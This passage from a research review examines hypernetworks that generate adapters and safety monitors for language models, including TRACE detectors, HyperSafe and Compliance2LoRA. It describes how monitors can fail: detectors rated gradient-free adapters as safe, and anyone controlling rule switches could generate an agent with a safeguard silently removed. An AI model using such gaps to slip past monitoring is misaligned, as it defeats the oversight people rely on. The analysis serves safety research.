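No published test appears to have used these detectors on adapters from a hypernetwork. The nearest evidence comes from ten adapters that Paul made without gradient descent. He calculated a direction from differences in the model's activations, such as those between refusing and complying, and wrote it into the adapter matrices. A detector trained on healthy and DPO adapters gave all ten a lower risk score than every DPO adapter, which is an AUROC of zero, the worst possible.

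This may exaggerate the problem, because the calculated adapters left the model unable to write coherent text at any strength tested. The detector may have been responding to that damage rather than to the absence of gradient descent. Either way, it rated these adapters as healthier than ones that only changed the model's preferences.

Some results suggest that networks generated by hypernetworks could be checked. TRACE's adapter references also worked on models whose full weights had changed, even though adapter training and full-weight training moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions for three of the four base models. Frontier models could also translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python, although that network was already laid out like a program. But a generator may produce patterns that ordinary training never does, and a detector could flag harmless ones or miss dangerous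 ones.

Researchers could test this with little compute, because they can generate adapters quickly with a hypernetwork. They could generate adapters from matched pairs of documents, one with instructions for an agent to comply with harmful requests and the other with instructions to refuse them. They could then score the adapters with TRACE, first using references from ordinary training and then using references from the same generator. If only the second set worked, engineers would need new references for each generator.

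### Generators that write readable networks

Another approach is to make the generator produce networks that people can understand. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, tried this with networks that compute the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. The generated networks had 16 inputs and 48 hidden units. A setting called β controlled how strongly the hypernetwork's training favored simple weights over accurate answers.

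They trained the hypernetwork from 33 random starting points and found that its networks used three main methods:

- **Double-sided.** Two hidden units handle each input, one for positive values and one for negative values, as in the earlier absolute-value network.
- **Pudding.** The network adds up all the inputs, then corrects for the negative ones.
- **Convexity.** The network adds up its responses to many random combinations of the inputs, which gives a rough approximation.

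If ReLU(x) is x for positive numbers and zero otherwise, the pudding method is

‖x‖₁ = 2 Σ ReLU(−xᵢ) + Σ xᵢ

For (3, −4), this gives 2 × 4 + (3 − 4) = 7. It needs 17 hidden units for 16 inputs, whereas the double-sided method needs 32. Liao and colleagues had expected only the double-sided method, but the pudding method was the most common. Some hypernetworks could also generate working networks for longer lists than those in training, which suggests they had learned a general way to build the network.

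A conventionally trained network with the same design was more accurate than the generated ones. The researchers could write formulas for the generated networks but had only a hypothesis about how the conventional one worked. They judged readability by looking at diagrams and did not ask other people to predict what the networks would do.

Preferring simple networks is similar to trusting short programs, and it has the same weakness, since a simple network can still contain a mistake. But readable weights would let an engineer look for that mistake directly. The researchers called their work preliminary and hoped to extend it to more realistic problems. There seems to be no published follow-up that extends it to control policies or language models, and most later generators are designed to produce networks that perform well, whether or not people can read the weights.

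### A safety network for each model

A generator could also leave a model's weights alone and produce a separate network to guard it. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, did this for language models that had become less safe after fine-tuning, which can happen even when the training data are harmless. Their system works in four steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on 50 ordinary prompts and average its activations in each layer.
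2. Feed these averages into a hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of a small side network.
3. For each new request, let the side network read the model's activations and estimate how likely the request is to be harmful.
4. Refuse if the estimate is above 0.5. Otherwise, let the model answer as usual.

To train the hypernetwork, the researchers fine-tuned a model on each of 22 datasets and trained a side network for each fine-tuned model. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce the side networks' weights and to classify requests correctly. In each experiment, it learned from 18 of the models and generated side networks for the other four. The three experiments covered 12 unseen models for each of two base models.

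The table gives average results for those 12 models. OneShot is a competing method that retrains the model on a single safety example. The first three rows for each base model show the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer:

| Base model and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | OneShot | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
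| LLaMA-3-8B, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy on ordinary tasks | 47.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, accuracy on ordinary tasks | 53.4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

HyperSafe reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 19–31% to almost zero, and no model stayed above 1%. The harmful training examples came only from BeaverTails, so the other two tests used unfamiliar requests. Average accuracy barely changed, although two LLaMA models each lost about 3.5 percentage points. The accuracy tests mostly use ordinary questions, so they might not show whether HyperSafe refuses legitimate requests that sound dangerous.

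Aliev and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier, had a harmful rate of 53.6% on BeaverTails. But even the least safe fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 43.1% of those requests. Llama Guard's figure therefore seems to include every harmful request that the classifier failed to flag, even those the model would have refused, which makes the comparison unfair.

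It isn't clear how much HyperSafe gains from generating a new side network for each model. A side network generated for one version of a model worked equally well on another version made by retraining all the weights on the same data. Removing the prompts specific to each model's subject also made little difference. The most informative test would be to give every model the same fixed side network, but the researchers don't report one.

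A more basic limit is that HyperSafe checks only the user's request. If the request is harmless but the generated agent pursues the wrong goal, nothing in the request would trigger the side network.

### Choosing which rules an agent follows

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses safety rules as the conditioning input to a hypernetwork. Different users may need different rules, depending on their age or location, for example. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of n rules, so training a separate model for each combination of eight rules would require 256 models. Compliance2LoRA instead uses one hypernetwork, which turns each rule into an embedding, combines the embeddings of the rules that the operator has switched on, and generates an adapter. Every layer of the language model uses the same adapter weights, which keeps the hypernetwork's output small.

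The researchers collected a reasoning model's answers to harmful prompts, with and without particular rules in the prompt. They then trained the hypernetwork to make the adapted model give the matching answer when the rules were absent from its prompt. Finally, they trained the hypernetwork on pairs of answers in which the better answer depended on which rules were turned on.

With every rule on, safety rates on new prompts were:

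| Method | 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary training on the rules | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% |

The advantage over ordinary training was small for the larger model. Compliance2LoRA also used far fewer tokens than putting the rules in the prompt, averaging 577 per request for the larger model, compared with 2,082.

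Switching off a rule generally made the model less safe in that category, so the hypernetwork was using its conditioning input. The effect was weaker for subjects such as violence, where the original model already tended to refuse. Pathmanathan and Huang then switched off pairs of rules, which the training data did not include. Switching off the misinformation and privacy rules cut references to them in the larger model's reasoning by 77% and 52%, and hardly changed references to the sexual-content rule. But switching off the privacy and sexual-content rules raised references to the misinformation rule by 34%, although that rule was still on. In the smaller model, those references fell by 20%.

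Of the systems described so far, this one comes closest to giving a created agent explicit limits through its weights. But the evidence covers only answers and written reasoning, not long tasks in which a rule might conflict with the agent's goal. The on–off control also creates a risk, because anyone who can change it can generate an agent without a particular safeguard, and nothing in the agent's prompt would show that it was missing.

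### Who checks the checker?

A generator that corrects other networks can have faults of its own. HyperSafe's hypernetwork has about 230 million weights, so it is no easier to read than many of the networks it might protect. If another generator were added to check it, that generator would need checking too.

A checker can be simpler than the network it checks. TRACE learns only the averages of its reference models, and anyone can in principle recalculate its score by hand. HyperSafe's side network can only allow or refuse a request, so a mistake in it can't give an agent new abilities. Engineers can also test one generator more thoroughly than they could test every network it produces.

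But networks made by the same generator also share its faults. When Aliev and colleagues removed instruction-following datasets from the hypernetwork's training, the average harmful rate across four new models rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the fault.
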